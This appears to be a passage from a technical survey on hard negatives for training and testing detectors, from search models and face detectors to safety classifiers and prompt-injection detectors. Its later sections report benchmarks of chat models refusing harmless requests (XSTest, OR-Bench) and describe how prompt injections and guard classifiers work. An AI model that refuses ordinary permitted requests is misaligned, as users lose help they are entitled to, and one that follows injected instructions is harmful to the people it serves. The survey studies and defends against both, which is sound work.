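A language model can also read the candidates and correct their labels. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o to find relevant passages among the negatives and relabel them as positives. GPT-4o mini was cheaper, but GPT-4o's judgements agreed much better with people's. Search models trained on the corrected data scored 0.7 to 1.4 points higher on BEIR, a collection of search tests from many fields, and 1.7 to 1.8 points higher on AIR-Bench, whose subjects were new to them. The scores are nDCG@10, which rates the first ten results on a scale of 0 to 100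 and gives more credit for relevant passages near the top.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, use an openly available language model and ask it for evidence:

1. The model copies out the part of each passage that answers the question, or reports that there is none.
2. It ranks the copied answers by how well they answer the question.
3. A negative that ranks above the labelled positive becomes a positive.
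4. A negative that contains an answer but ranks lower leaves the training set, because its label is doubtful.
5. A passage without an answer stays as a negative.

Choi and colleagues trained the same small search model on several versions of one dataset and tested it on 16 of the BEIR datasets. Seven of these covered subjects absent from the training data.

| Treatment of the hard negatives | All 16 sets | Seven unfamiliar sets |
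|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 42.5 |
| Limit of 95% of the positive's score | 51.1 | 43.1 |
| Relabelling with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 51.5 | 44.5 |
| Relabelling only, with Qwen3-32B | 51.1 | 43.2 |
| Removal only, with Qwen3-32B | 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Relabelling and removal, with Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 44.6 |

Every treatment helped, but none by more than about two points. Choi and colleagues' full method leads overall and is nearly tied with Thakur and colleagues' method on the unfamiliar datasets. The gains are much smaller than in *RocketQA*, where unfiltered negatives did more damage. Qwen3-32B relabelled or removed 38% of the negatives here, while the check on MS MARCO found that about 70% of the negatives were relevant.

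Relabelling with a weak model can make the data worse. When Choi and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the score fell to 50.1, below the score for the untreated data. The smaller model relabelled or removed 70% of the negatives, almost twice as many as Qwen3-32B, so it probably threw out many good ones. Even Qwen3-32B's labels agreed only moderately with people's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 on 500 pairs that the researchers selected to include difficult cases.

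Strict filtering can also leave some questions with too few negatives. In *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval*, Huang, Mo and colleagues (2025) keep as negatives only passages that a language model judges irrelevant. If too few remain, the model summarises the positive passage and writes a new question from the summary. They then search with that question to find more candidates.

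### When random negatives work better

Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues (2026), in *WebFAQ 2.0*, mined hard negatives from questions and answers published on websites. They trained one search model on random negatives and another on the four highest-ranked hard negatives for each question. On MIRACL, a separate multilingual test, the model trained on hard negatives scored lower than the one trained on random negatives in all six languages reported. In four of them, it also scored lower than it had before this training.

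| Language | Before this training | Random negatives | Top four hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 36.1 | 50.5 | 40.3 |
| English | 30.6 | 37.2 | 23.8 |
| Indonesian | 28.1 | 36.1 | 26.6 |
| Japanese | 27.6 | 39.8 | 31.4 |
| Korean | 39.3 | 42.4 | 35.3 |
| Russian | 29.6 | 39.6 | 27.6 |

Dinzinger and colleagues blame mislabelled negatives, which seems plausible given the data. Almost 60% of it concerns travel and hospitality, where many hotels presumably publish nearly the same answer to the same question. Some questions are also unclear without the page they came from. For example, reassuring answers from many other clinics would fit the question "Will it be painful?", which comes from a podiatrist's site.

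Filtering helped, but random negatives still did better overall. Dinzinger and colleagues used a different rule from Qu and colleagues, so this result doesn't clearly count against Qu and colleagues' filter. Dinzinger and colleagues discarded candidates that their cross-encoder scored above 0.9 or below 0.1 and sampled from the rest. Qu and colleagues kept the candidates below 0.1 and dropped those between 0.1 and 0.9 as too uncertain. The two cross-encoders may not use the same scale, but Dinzinger and colleagues' filter could easily have kept many doubtful passages.

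Dinzinger and colleagues trained a third model without yes-or-no labels. It learned to reproduce the differences between the cross-encoder's scores, so that an unlabelled answer with a high score would stay close to the question. In most of the other languages, this model beat the ones trained on hard negatives, but it lost accuracy in English.

Graded scores also suit cases where relevance is a matter of degree. *Learning video retrieval models with relevance-aware online mining* (2022) found that more than half of the hard negatives mined from EPIC-Kitchens-100, a collection of kitchen videos, were at least partly relevant to the query, and 13% were fully relevant. For example, a video of someone slicing a tomato is a poor match for "slice an onion", but a better match than a video of someone washing a pan.

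### Unstable training

Very hard negatives can disrupt training even if every label is right. The best-known case is FaceNet, a face-recognition system that Google researchers published in 2015. FaceNet learned from triplets: a photograph of a person (the anchor), another photograph of the same person (the positive) and a photograph of someone else (the negative). Its loss was

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

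where d(a, p) is the squared distance between the embeddings of the anchor and the positive, d(a, n) is the squared distance between those of the anchor and the negative, and m is a margin of 0.2. The loss is zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by at least the margin.

The researchers found that always choosing the hardest negative could make the network collapse early in training, giving every face the same embedding. The loss formula shows why this can happen. An untrained network often places a different person's face closer to the anchor than the positive is. Suppose d(a, p) is 0.9 and the hardest negative is at 0.3. The loss is then 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.8. If the network gives all faces the same embedding, every distance is zero and the loss falls to 0.2, even though the network can no longer tell people apart.

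FaceNet avoided this by choosing semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. With d(a, p) at 0.9, a semi-hard negative lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its loss is between 0 and 0.2, so collapse would raise the loss. Developers can recognise a collapse when the loss settles at the margin and the distances between different people's faces shrink towards zero.

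The contrastive loss used in search has a related problem at low temperatures. One or two negatives very similar to the query can supply nearly all of the gradient that pushes negatives away, so an update depends heavily on which of these are in the batch. A higher temperature spreads the gradient over more negatives.

Later work on search also tends to favour moderate difficulty. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* describes SimANS, a method that samples negatives ranked near the positive, which are neither too hard nor too easy. The developers of SimANS found these negatives more informative and less likely to be mislabelled. Wischounig and colleagues describe TriSampler, which selects negatives that are similar to the question but clearly different from the positive passage. They also note that some developers start with random negatives and add hard ones later,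 because an untrained model gains little from hard negatives.

Training on hard negatives alone sometimes works. *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) trained networks to link a name in a text to the right entry in a list of people, places and other things. One network trained only on hard negatives included the right entry among its top 64 candidates 84.87% of the time, compared with 82.06% for an earlier system trained on a mixture of hard and random negatives. The networks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. This task avoids much of the labelling problem, because a name normally has one correct entry. The researchers also sampled new hard negatives in each pass through the data instead of always taking the hardest.

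### Distorted probabilities

A detector can rank inputs well and still output misleading probabilities. Suppose 10,000 inputs look alike to a detector and 100 of them contain the target, so the correct probability for each is 1%. To save time, the developer trains on all 100 positives but only a random 1% of the 9,900 negatives. The training set contains 100 positives and 99 negatives, so the detector learns to output about 50%.

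This error is easy to correct. If *q* is the probability that the detector reports and *r* is the share of negatives that the developer kept, the true probability is

p = rq / (rq + 1 − q)

With *r* = 0.01, a reported 50% becomes 1% and a reported 90% becomes 8.3%. The formula works because random sampling raises the ratio of positives to negatives by the same factor, 1/*r*, for every kind of input. The correction does not change the order of the scores, so developers who only need a ranking can skip it.

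It doesn't work for mined negatives, because mining keeps a different share of each kind. For example, a face detector might process two kinds of window, face-like foliage and pale, blurred patches, with faces in 1% of each. Of the windows without a face, mining keeps all the foliage, which the detector tends to misclassify, but only 1% of the blurred patches.

| | Face-like foliage | Blurred patches |
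|---|---|---|
| True probability of a face | 1% | 1% |
| Share of negatives kept | 100% | 1% |
| Probability the detector reports | 1% | 50% |
| The same after correction with *r* = 0.01 | 0.01% | 1% |

The correction fixes the estimated probability of a face for the blurred patches but makes it a hundred times too low for the foliage. No single value of *r* would fix both.

A developer who knew the chance that mining had kept each negative could restore the balance by giving more weight to the rarely kept ones. But mining usually excludes easy negatives entirely, and reweighting can't make up for examples missing from the training set. Felzenszwalb and colleagues' proof that mining can give the same result as training on every window doesn't solve this problem either, because it applies to an SVM, whose scores are not probabilities.

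The developer therefore has to recalibrate the finished detector on natural data. This means running it on a random sample of the inputs it will meet in use, having people label them, and comparing the scores with the labels. If 80 of 1,000 inputs with scores near 0.9 contain the target, a score of 0.9 should count as a probability of 8%. One common method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve to such data:

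p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b)))

where *s* is the detector's raw score and *a* and *b* are the two numbers to be fitted.

Recalibration requires a lot of labeling when targets are rare. If one input in 10,000 contains the target, a random sample of 100,000 has only about ten positives. Developers can label fewer inputs by taking every input with a high score and a random 1% of the rest, then counting each input from that 1% 100 times. Unlike mining, this uses known sampling rates, so the estimate is correct on average. It can still be noisy, because a single missed target among the low scores counts as 100. Developers also have to recalibrate if the share of targets changes, since a detector calibrated where 1% of inputs contain the target will report probabilities that are too high where only 0.1% do.

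### Narrow gains and lost positives

A detector trained on mined negatives learns about the look-alikes that the mining happened to find. It may learn little about other kinds, and it may start to reject real targets that resemble the look-alikes. For instance, Sung's face detector missed more faces when its training set included earlier false alarms.

*Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026) reports both problems in legal search. The researchers trained a reranker, which reorders the results of a first search, with four ways of choosing negatives. On the CSAID benchmark, negatives chosen in advance by an embedding model raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.6635 to 0.8013. On the STARD benchmark, both ways of choosing negatives in advance lowered every measure reported, which a developer who tested only on CSAID would have missed.

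Mining continuously during training gave the highest mean reciprocal rank on CSAID, 0.8016, but Recall@30, the share of relevant documents among the first 30 results, fell from 0.6270 to 0.5221. One measure can rise while the other falls because mean reciprocal rank depends only on the position of the first relevant document. This reranker might be better for a lawyer who needs one good precedent, but it would not be better for one who needs all of them. The four configurations also differed in training settings, so the choice of negatives may not explain all of these changes.

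Choosing new negatives once per pass through the data gave the best STARD results, which suggests that updating the negatives can help. But updating them continuously didn't improve recall on CSAID.

A detector trained on a fixed set of look-alikes can still mistake similar ones for its target. In *Breakout-picker*, Wang, Ma and Wu (2026) trained a network to find borehole breakouts, places where stress in the rock makes the wall of a drilled hole flake away. They picked the negatives by hand, including wide fractures and grooves known as keyseats, which look like breakouts in acoustic images. The trained network still mistook a wide fracture for a breakout. Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to the limited variety of the training samples and to the network's own limits.

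They added a test based on physics. Breakouts normally form in pairs on opposite sides of the hole, so the program accepts detections only if exactly two occur at the same depth, 160 to 200 degrees apart. This rule can reject kinds of look-alike that were never in the training set. It can also reject real breakouts, because some form on only one side, and three can form about 120 degrees apart when the horizontal stresses are nearly equal.

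Another remedy is to use more varied negatives. Wischounig and colleagues warn that negatives from a keyword search can bias a model towards matching words, and that the search misses confusing passages that use different words. Some methods group the collection by meaning and take negatives from several groups, so that one kind of look-alike doesn't dominate. Adding random negatives keeps ordinary material in the training set. None of these remedies guarantees that the detector will still find its targets, so developers need to measure recall on natural data after each round of mining.

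### Testing with hard negatives

A test made only of random negatives can hide most of a detector's false alarms. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, Gupta (2026) built a benchmark for deciding whether two suppliers belong to the same corporate family. It contains 54,864 pairs of names from US federal contract records, in which suppliers report their own parent companies. The benchmark has three negatives for every positive. Some negatives pair a company with a random unrelated parent, and others with an unrelated parent whose name shares a distinctive word. In a third kind, the pair shares a blocking key, a feature that real systems use to decide which pairs to compare.

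The table shows the false positive rate, the share of negatives that a method wrongly accepts. TF-IDF here compares the three-letter sequences in the two names, giving more weight to rare ones. MiniLM compares the names' embeddings.

| Negatives | TF-IDF | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same blocking key | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Shared distinctive word | 4.6% | 6.5% |

The methods look equally good and almost perfect on random negatives. On the harder negatives, which method is better depends on how the negatives were chosen, so an average over all three kinds would depend on the proportion of each.

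Even a false-positive rate of 3.2% can be too high in practice. One common blocking rule, which compares only suppliers whose names share a distinctive word, yields about 1.5 million pairs from the full records. Fewer than 10,000 of these are confirmed links in the records. If TF-IDF wrongly accepted 3.2% of the rest, it would produce nearly 49,000 false matches. At best, about one in six of the pairs it accepted would be correct, compared with 89.6% on the benchmark.

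Hard negatives can also introduce a shortcut into a test. In an earlier version of Gupta's benchmark, each negative paired two subsidiaries, while each positive paired a subsidiary with its parent. Parent companies often had no address in the records because they don't sell to the government themselves. A model could separate the two groups by checking whether both companies had an address, and it did very well without learning anything about ownership. Gupta fixed this by pairing every subsidiary in the negatives with a parent from another corporate family.

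If a developer tests on look-alikes from the same search that supplied the training negatives, a good score may only show that the detector has learned those kinds of look-alike. Testing on look-alikes from a separate search with a different model, or on ones that people collect independently, gives a better idea of how the detector handles new kinds. People should check the labels in either case, because a correct detection counts as a false alarm if the test example is wrongly labelled as a negative.

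Testing a detector on negatives, however hard, can't show how many targets it misses. In Gupta's benchmark, MiniLM found all the links between companies with identical names and 64.3% of those between companies whose names shared a distinctive word. It found 4.7% when the names shared no distinctive word, as with HEICO and its subsidiary Blue Aerospace.

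## Hard negatives for detectors of harmful text

Companies that offer a language model often run a separate detector beside it, called a guard or safety classifier. Some detectors look for harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Others look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or other document to redirect a model that reads it. A detector can check text before it reaches the model, the model's answer before it reaches the user, or both.

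The hard negatives for a detector of harmful text are harmless texts that share words or form with harmful ones. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" contains the word "kill" but asks how to stop a computer program. Similarly, a programmer might ask whether she can ignore a warning, and many prompt injections begin with the word "ignore".

### False alarms when harmful texts are rare

Suppose 1 text in 10,000 is harmful and a detector catches 95% of harmful texts. A million texts then include 100 harmful ones, and the number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the detector flags.

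| False positive rate | Harmful texts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

Catching the other five harmful texts would hardly change the precision in the last column. With a false positive rate of 1%, perfect recall would raise it only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

Computer security has had this problem for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 49% had correctly matched a suspicious pattern, but the activity had a legitimate business reason.

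The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If people review each alarm, a false one wastes their time. If the detector blocks the text, the user gets no answer. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, point out that a user can sometimes rephrase a question that a chat model refuses, but a blocked text never reaches the model.

A false positive rate of about 1% is realistic for a research detector. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents HERALD, which reads a language model's internal activity layer by layer. Its false positive rate averaged 1.1% to 1.4% over seven sets of harmless prompts, depending on which of four language models it read. It raised no false alarms on the coding prompts or the school mathematics problems, but flagged 2.9% to 6.1% of the general instructions in Alpaca. A developer whose users mostly ask general questions could therefore see several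 times the average rate.

### Harmless questions that chat models refuse

Two widely used collections of look-alikes were made to test chat models, which can refuse requests without a separate detector. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions by hand, 25 of each of ten types. Some use figures of speech, such as killing time at an airport. Others ask how to gut a fish, what a dangerous word means, or what a fictional character's password is. The researchers also made small edits to the safe questions to produce 200 unsafe ones, so "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Without the unsafe questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

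The table shows the share of questions that each model fully or partly refused. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, and the one used here stresses safety.

| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with system prompt | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2, without | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, with system prompt | 18.8% | 96.5% |
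| Mistral 7B, without | 1.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. They suspect that "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but Meta hasn't published the data that would confirm this. Vocabulary may not fully explain the refusals, since Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that were safe because of their context, such as a video game, and often mentioned the game in its refusal. GPT-4's refusals were more concentrated, with 13 of its 16 full refusals being of questions about the private details of fictional characters.

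The researchers labelled the answers by hand and also tried a program that counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase like "I'm sorry". The program counted 13.2% of GPT-4's answers as refusals, compared with 8.4% by hand. It wrongly counted an answer about disposing of a dead hamster, because the answer began by saying sorry about the hamster.

XSTest is now fairly easy for good detectors. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.00% for the detector LR-Guard, which would be 10 of the 250 safe questions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 95.26%. If the test used all 450 questions, LR-Guard must have caught 191 of the 200 unsafe ones.

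Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate the look-alikes in *OR-Bench*. A model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five requests that sounded risky but were meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten requests were harmless, which left 80,000. The researchers also made a hard subset of about 1,000 requests that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, and added 600 toxic requests as a check.

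The hard subset is an adversarially filtered test, so it exaggerates how often models refuse harmless requests. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. The subset is still useful for comparing versions of a model. Llama 2 70B refused 96.0% of it, Llama 3 70B refused 37.7%, and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3.0%. The earliest tested version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% and the latest refused 12.7%, but the latest version refused only 62% of the toxic requests.

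Some refusals in the hard subset may be correct. In a check against experts, the three voting models passed 16% of toxic requests as harmless. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten requests were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,440 requests, more than the hard subset contains. The filter probably raised the share of toxic requests in the hard subset. Cui and colleagues say that the starting share was below 10%, which would lower these numbers.

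### Harmless texts that contain "ignore"

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject to test prompt-injection detectors on harmless texts. They ranked words by frequency in known injections and in ordinary prompts, then picked out those that ranked much higher in the injections. GPT-4o mini and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining trigger words, and people checked the results. The final set has 339 texts, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words.

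The table also shows how the detectors did on other harmless texts and on real injections. InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, renamed it. The figures are from the 2024 version.

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on other harmless texts | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
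| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, used as a detector | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard (PIGuard) | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu compare ProtectAIv2's 56.6% accuracy on NotInject with the 50% expected from guessing, although a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100% because the set contains only harmless texts. Llama Guard 3 scores close to 100% but misses most injections.

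Their remedy searches the detector's vocabulary for its hard negatives:

1. Train the detector on ordinary data.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A single token can't be an attack, so every alarm is false.
3. Have GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless texts that use the flagged tokens, alone or in combinations of two or three.
4. Add these texts to the training data and train a new detector from scratch.

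Nobody has to label the alarms, as in Sung's search of pictures without faces. The remedy cut false alarms on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of injections caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Training from scratch mattered, since false alarms stayed at 31.9% when Li and Liu only trained the existing detector further on the new texts.

The false alarms came partly from an earlier improvement to the detector. Li and Liu had generated 435 extra training texts to cover formats that injections often use, such as emails and tables. These texts helped the detector catch more injections but raised its false alarm rate on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%.

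The remedy would probably help less elsewhere than it does on NotInject. GPT-4o mini wrote both the test texts and the new training texts from the same instructions, and each text in both sets contains one, two or three suspicious words. Even after the remedy, the detector flags 14.3% of the other harmless texts. If it performed the same where 1 text in 10,000 was an injection, about 1 alarm in 1,850 would be correct.

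More recent detectors do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for its own detector, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard's false positive rate rises from 0% on texts with one trigger word to 3.5% on texts with three, and IBM Granite's rises from 1.8% to 10.6%. There are only 113 texts for each number of trigger words, so Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is four mistakes.

### Look-alikes that nobody wrote as a test

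A detector can pass a test made of invented sentences and still fail on real ones. Shire and Kim assembled 872 harmless prompts from three public collections, including real conversations with chatbots. They selected prompts on topics such as security, system prompts and instructions, whether or not any detector had flagged them. They also had 600 look-alikes written to order. Two people labelled a sample of 200 prompts from the combined set as harmless or not and agreed on 199, so wrong labels can't explain much of the result.

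Their best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, had an F1 score of 98.8% on ordinary test data, where it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts. But it flagged 31% of the prompts from public collections and 48% of the written ones.

The overall false positive rate depends on how often people write about such topics. If 1% of harmless texts do, a detector that flags 31% of those texts and 1.2% of the rest flags about 1.5% of all harmless texts. In a tool for programmers, where the share might be 10%, it would flag about 4.2%.

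Raising the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem, because many false alarms get high scores. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector scored 32% of the look-alikes above 0.9 and 63% below 0.1. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors. Among the thresholds that kept the F1 score at 95% or higher, the lowest false positive rate on the public prompts was still between 23% and 28% on average, depending on the detector.

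A simple list of suspicious words and patterns caught only 3.5% of injections but flagged 22.9% of the look-alikes, which gives an idea of how much vocabulary contributes.

### Making look-alikes for training

Developers who train on look-alikes can have people write them, generate them in matched pairs or collect them from real use. Hand-written look-alikes are easy to control, and XSTest shows how small the difference between a harmless text and a harmful one can be. But people tend to miss the kinds they haven't thought of. When Shire and Kim added hand-written look-alikes to the training data, false alarms on the hand-written test prompts almost disappeared, but most of those on prompts from public collections remained. Adding more look-alikes of the same kind didn't remove them. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on look-alikes from public collections would.

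Matched pairs are meant to make suspicious words uninformative. Suppose that "kill" appears in 100 training texts and 90 of them are harmful. A detector that looks only at that word will learn that any text containing it is probably harmful. If the developer adds 80 harmless texts containing "kill", the word appears in equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, and the detector has to use the rest of the sentence.

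*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report by Astroware AI, describes a large-scale use of this approach. The method starts from a written set of rules with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes harmful requests and a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, such as journalism, teaching or medical care. The training data also includes ordinary harmless prompts.

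The smaller of the two HaloGuard models averages a 4.3% false positive rate and misses 9.5% of harmful prompts across seven tests. The larger one has a false positive rate of 3.5%. These are the company's own measurements. They describe the finished detectors, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed.

For a risk with 1,000 harmful examples, *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) allows at most 3,000 negatives, of which at most 1,000 can be look-alikes from matched pairs. If there are 1,000 look-alikes, the other 2,000 negatives are split evenly between examples from other risk categories and ordinary harmless texts. The limit on look-alikes keeps them from outnumbering the harmful examples they resemble.

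Developers can also run the current detector on real traffic and have people label the texts it flags, which is the closest equivalent to mining in rounds for face detectors. This finds harmless texts that resemble harmful ones and that developers wouldn't think to write themselves. But real traffic also contains harmful texts, and careless labellers can mark these as negatives. Privacy rules may also limit what labellers can read.

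Mining can miss the hardest cases if it keeps only those the model sometimes gets right. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains chat models on harmless requests with suspicious framings, such as role play. The model answers each request four times, and one answer that isn't a refusal becomes the training target. If the model refuses all four times, the method drops the request.

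An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 9% of the requests were dropped because it refused them four times in a row. If every request had been equally likely to be refused, only about 0.1% would have been dropped. The dropped requests accounted for roughly half of all refusals, so training never used the requests that the model refused most consistently. Another model, or a person, could write answers for those.

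### Classifiers and probes in production

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes detectors that check both requests and answers. Anthropic trained them on texts that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. To measure false alarms, Anthropic tested the detectors on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, where they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

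Some of the 19 refusals may have been correct. But if only 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, nearly all of the refusals would be false alarms, and about 2.4% of the alarms from a detector with that false positive rate and 95% recall would be correct. Because the sample is small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

Companies have since added activation probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes while processing a text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google added probes to its production Gemini models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems, using refusal rates from each system's first week in production. The first stage of the final system checks every exchange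 with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's numbers. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier that processes the question and answer together. The developers found the final system's refusal rate acceptable and its resistance to misuse the best of the four.

Two stages in sequence can have a much lower false positive rate than either stage alone. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless texts and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, only 0.1% of harmless texts cause an alarm. Recall also falls, because both stages have to catch a harmful text. If each stage catches 97% of the harmful texts it receives, the system catches about 94%.

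The harmless texts that reach the second stage are all false alarms from the first, so they are hard negatives for the first stage. A second stage trained only on random harmless texts would be poorly prepared for them. However, the production figures are for complete systems, so we can't tell from them how much training on look-alikes reduced the false alarms.

### Whether look-alikes teach a detector to miss harmful texts

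Look-alikes can create the opposite shortcut. If nearly all the training texts that mention a film script are harmless, a detector may learn to treat any request that mentions one as harmless. Matched pairs should prevent this if harmful and harmless requests mention film scripts about equally often.

A small loss of recall may be worth accepting. Suppose training on look-alikes cuts the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% but also cuts recall from 95% to 90%. In a million texts with 100 harmful ones, alarms fall from about 10,100 to 1,090, while missed harmful texts rise from 5 to 10. That is probably a good trade for a detector of rude messages, but it may not be for one that detects help with biological weapons.

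Several results suggest that fewer false alarms tend to come with more misses. In OR-Bench, models that refused more toxic requests usually refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. When Cui and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to be safe as well as helpful, it refused about 35% more of the toxic requests and about 55% more of the harmless ones. But neither result involves training on look-alikes, and a model can become more cautious without getting better at distinguishing toxic requests from harmless ones.

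Li and Liu's experiments give more direct evidence. An existing method for discouraging shortcuts reduced false alarms on NotInject to 13.3%, almost as much as their own remedy did, but the share of injections caught fell from 76.0% to 65.5%. With their own remedy, which uses generated look-alikes, the detector caught slightly more injections than before. Whether recall falls therefore seems to depend on how developers reduce false alarms.

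Shire and Kim also saw no measurable loss of performance on ordinary test data after adding look-alikes. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, trained a prompt-injection detector on examples generated to fit the context of particular applications, and reported large reductions in both false alarms and misses.

But a detector can keep its recall on ordinary harmful texts and still miss those that resemble the harmless look-alikes it was trained on. Testing it on harmful counterparts of the look-alikes can reveal this. XSTest creates such counterparts by making small edits to safe prompts. Ideally, the test counterparts would come from a different source than the training pairs.

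Doubtful labels make such losses harder to measure. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that many of its detector's apparent misses were debatable, including "Are you doing well today?", which annotators had marked as unsafe because of the conversation around it. Astroware AI likewise concluded that most of HaloGuard's apparent misses were labelling errors in the tests. A developer benefits from that conclusion, so people outside the company should check the labels.

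Hand-written security rules can accumulate exceptions over the years. When a rule raises too many false alarms, analysts add an exclusion for the harmless activity that triggers it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to a public collection of such rules and found that maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Each exclusion may have been reasonable when maintainers added it, but it narrows what the rule can find. A neural detector doesn't store its exceptions as a list, so if it learns too many from harmless look-alikes, its developers can find them only by testing it on harmful texts.

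## What reduces natural failures

A newly trained ResNet-50 classifies 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly, while the best image encoders of 2025 classify more than 90%. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into an embedding that other programs can use. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), Bolya, Huang and colleagues report 92.6% for the largest version of Meta's encoder. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 85.5% for Seed-ViT, a smaller encoder. The table compares these results with the older ones from Hendrycks and colleagues and the 2023 measurement of CLIP by Taesiri and colleagues.

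| Date of result | Model | Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2021 | ResNet-50 | 1.2 million (ImageNet) | 2.17% |
| By 2021 | ResNet-50 with CutMix | 1.2 million | 7.3% |
| By 2021 | ResNet-50 with extra labelled data | About 14 million (ImageNet-21K) | 11.41% |
| By 2021 | Res2Net-152 | 1.2 million | 22.4% |
| By 2021 | DeiT-base | 1.2 million | 28.2% |
| 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million, with captions | 71.28% |
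| 2025 | Seed-ViT | 4.8 billion with captions, 2.2 billion without | 85.5% |
| 2025 | Perception Encoder, largest version | 5.4 billion, with captions | 92.6% |

The last three models are zero-shot classifiers, meaning they were never trained on ImageNet's labels. They compare the picture's embedding with the embeddings of short phrases such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and select the phrase whose embedding is closest.

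The best encoders score higher on ImageNet-A than the 90% estimated for the students who built it, so some of the students' mistakes were probably real errors and not the result of faulty labels. These encoders have little room left to improve on the dataset.

### Augmentation and network design

Data augmentation alters the training pictures so that a network can't rely too much on any one cue. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several kinds on ResNet-50. Cutout, which hides random parts of each picture, gave 4.4% accuracy. Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, gave 6.6%. CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, did best with 7.3%.

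Training ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the style of random artworks made it favour shape over texture, but raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. A preference for texture may still contribute to the failures on this dataset.

Changes to the network helped more. ResNet-152, which has about three times as many layers as ResNet-50, scored 6.1%. Replacing the standard building blocks of ResNet-50 with Res2Net blocks, which process features at several scales, raised its score to 14.59%. A deeper network with Res2Net blocks reached 22.4%. DeiT-base, a transformer, scored 28.2%, although its training included Mixup, which had added about four points to ResNet-50.

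EfficientNet-B7 scored higher still, at 44.7%, after AdvProp training on ImageNet alone. Much of the early progress therefore needed no new photographs. *Exploratory Research on Defense against Natural Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Zhu, Yang and Zhu, 2025) compared convolutional networks and also found that design mattered more than the number of weights.

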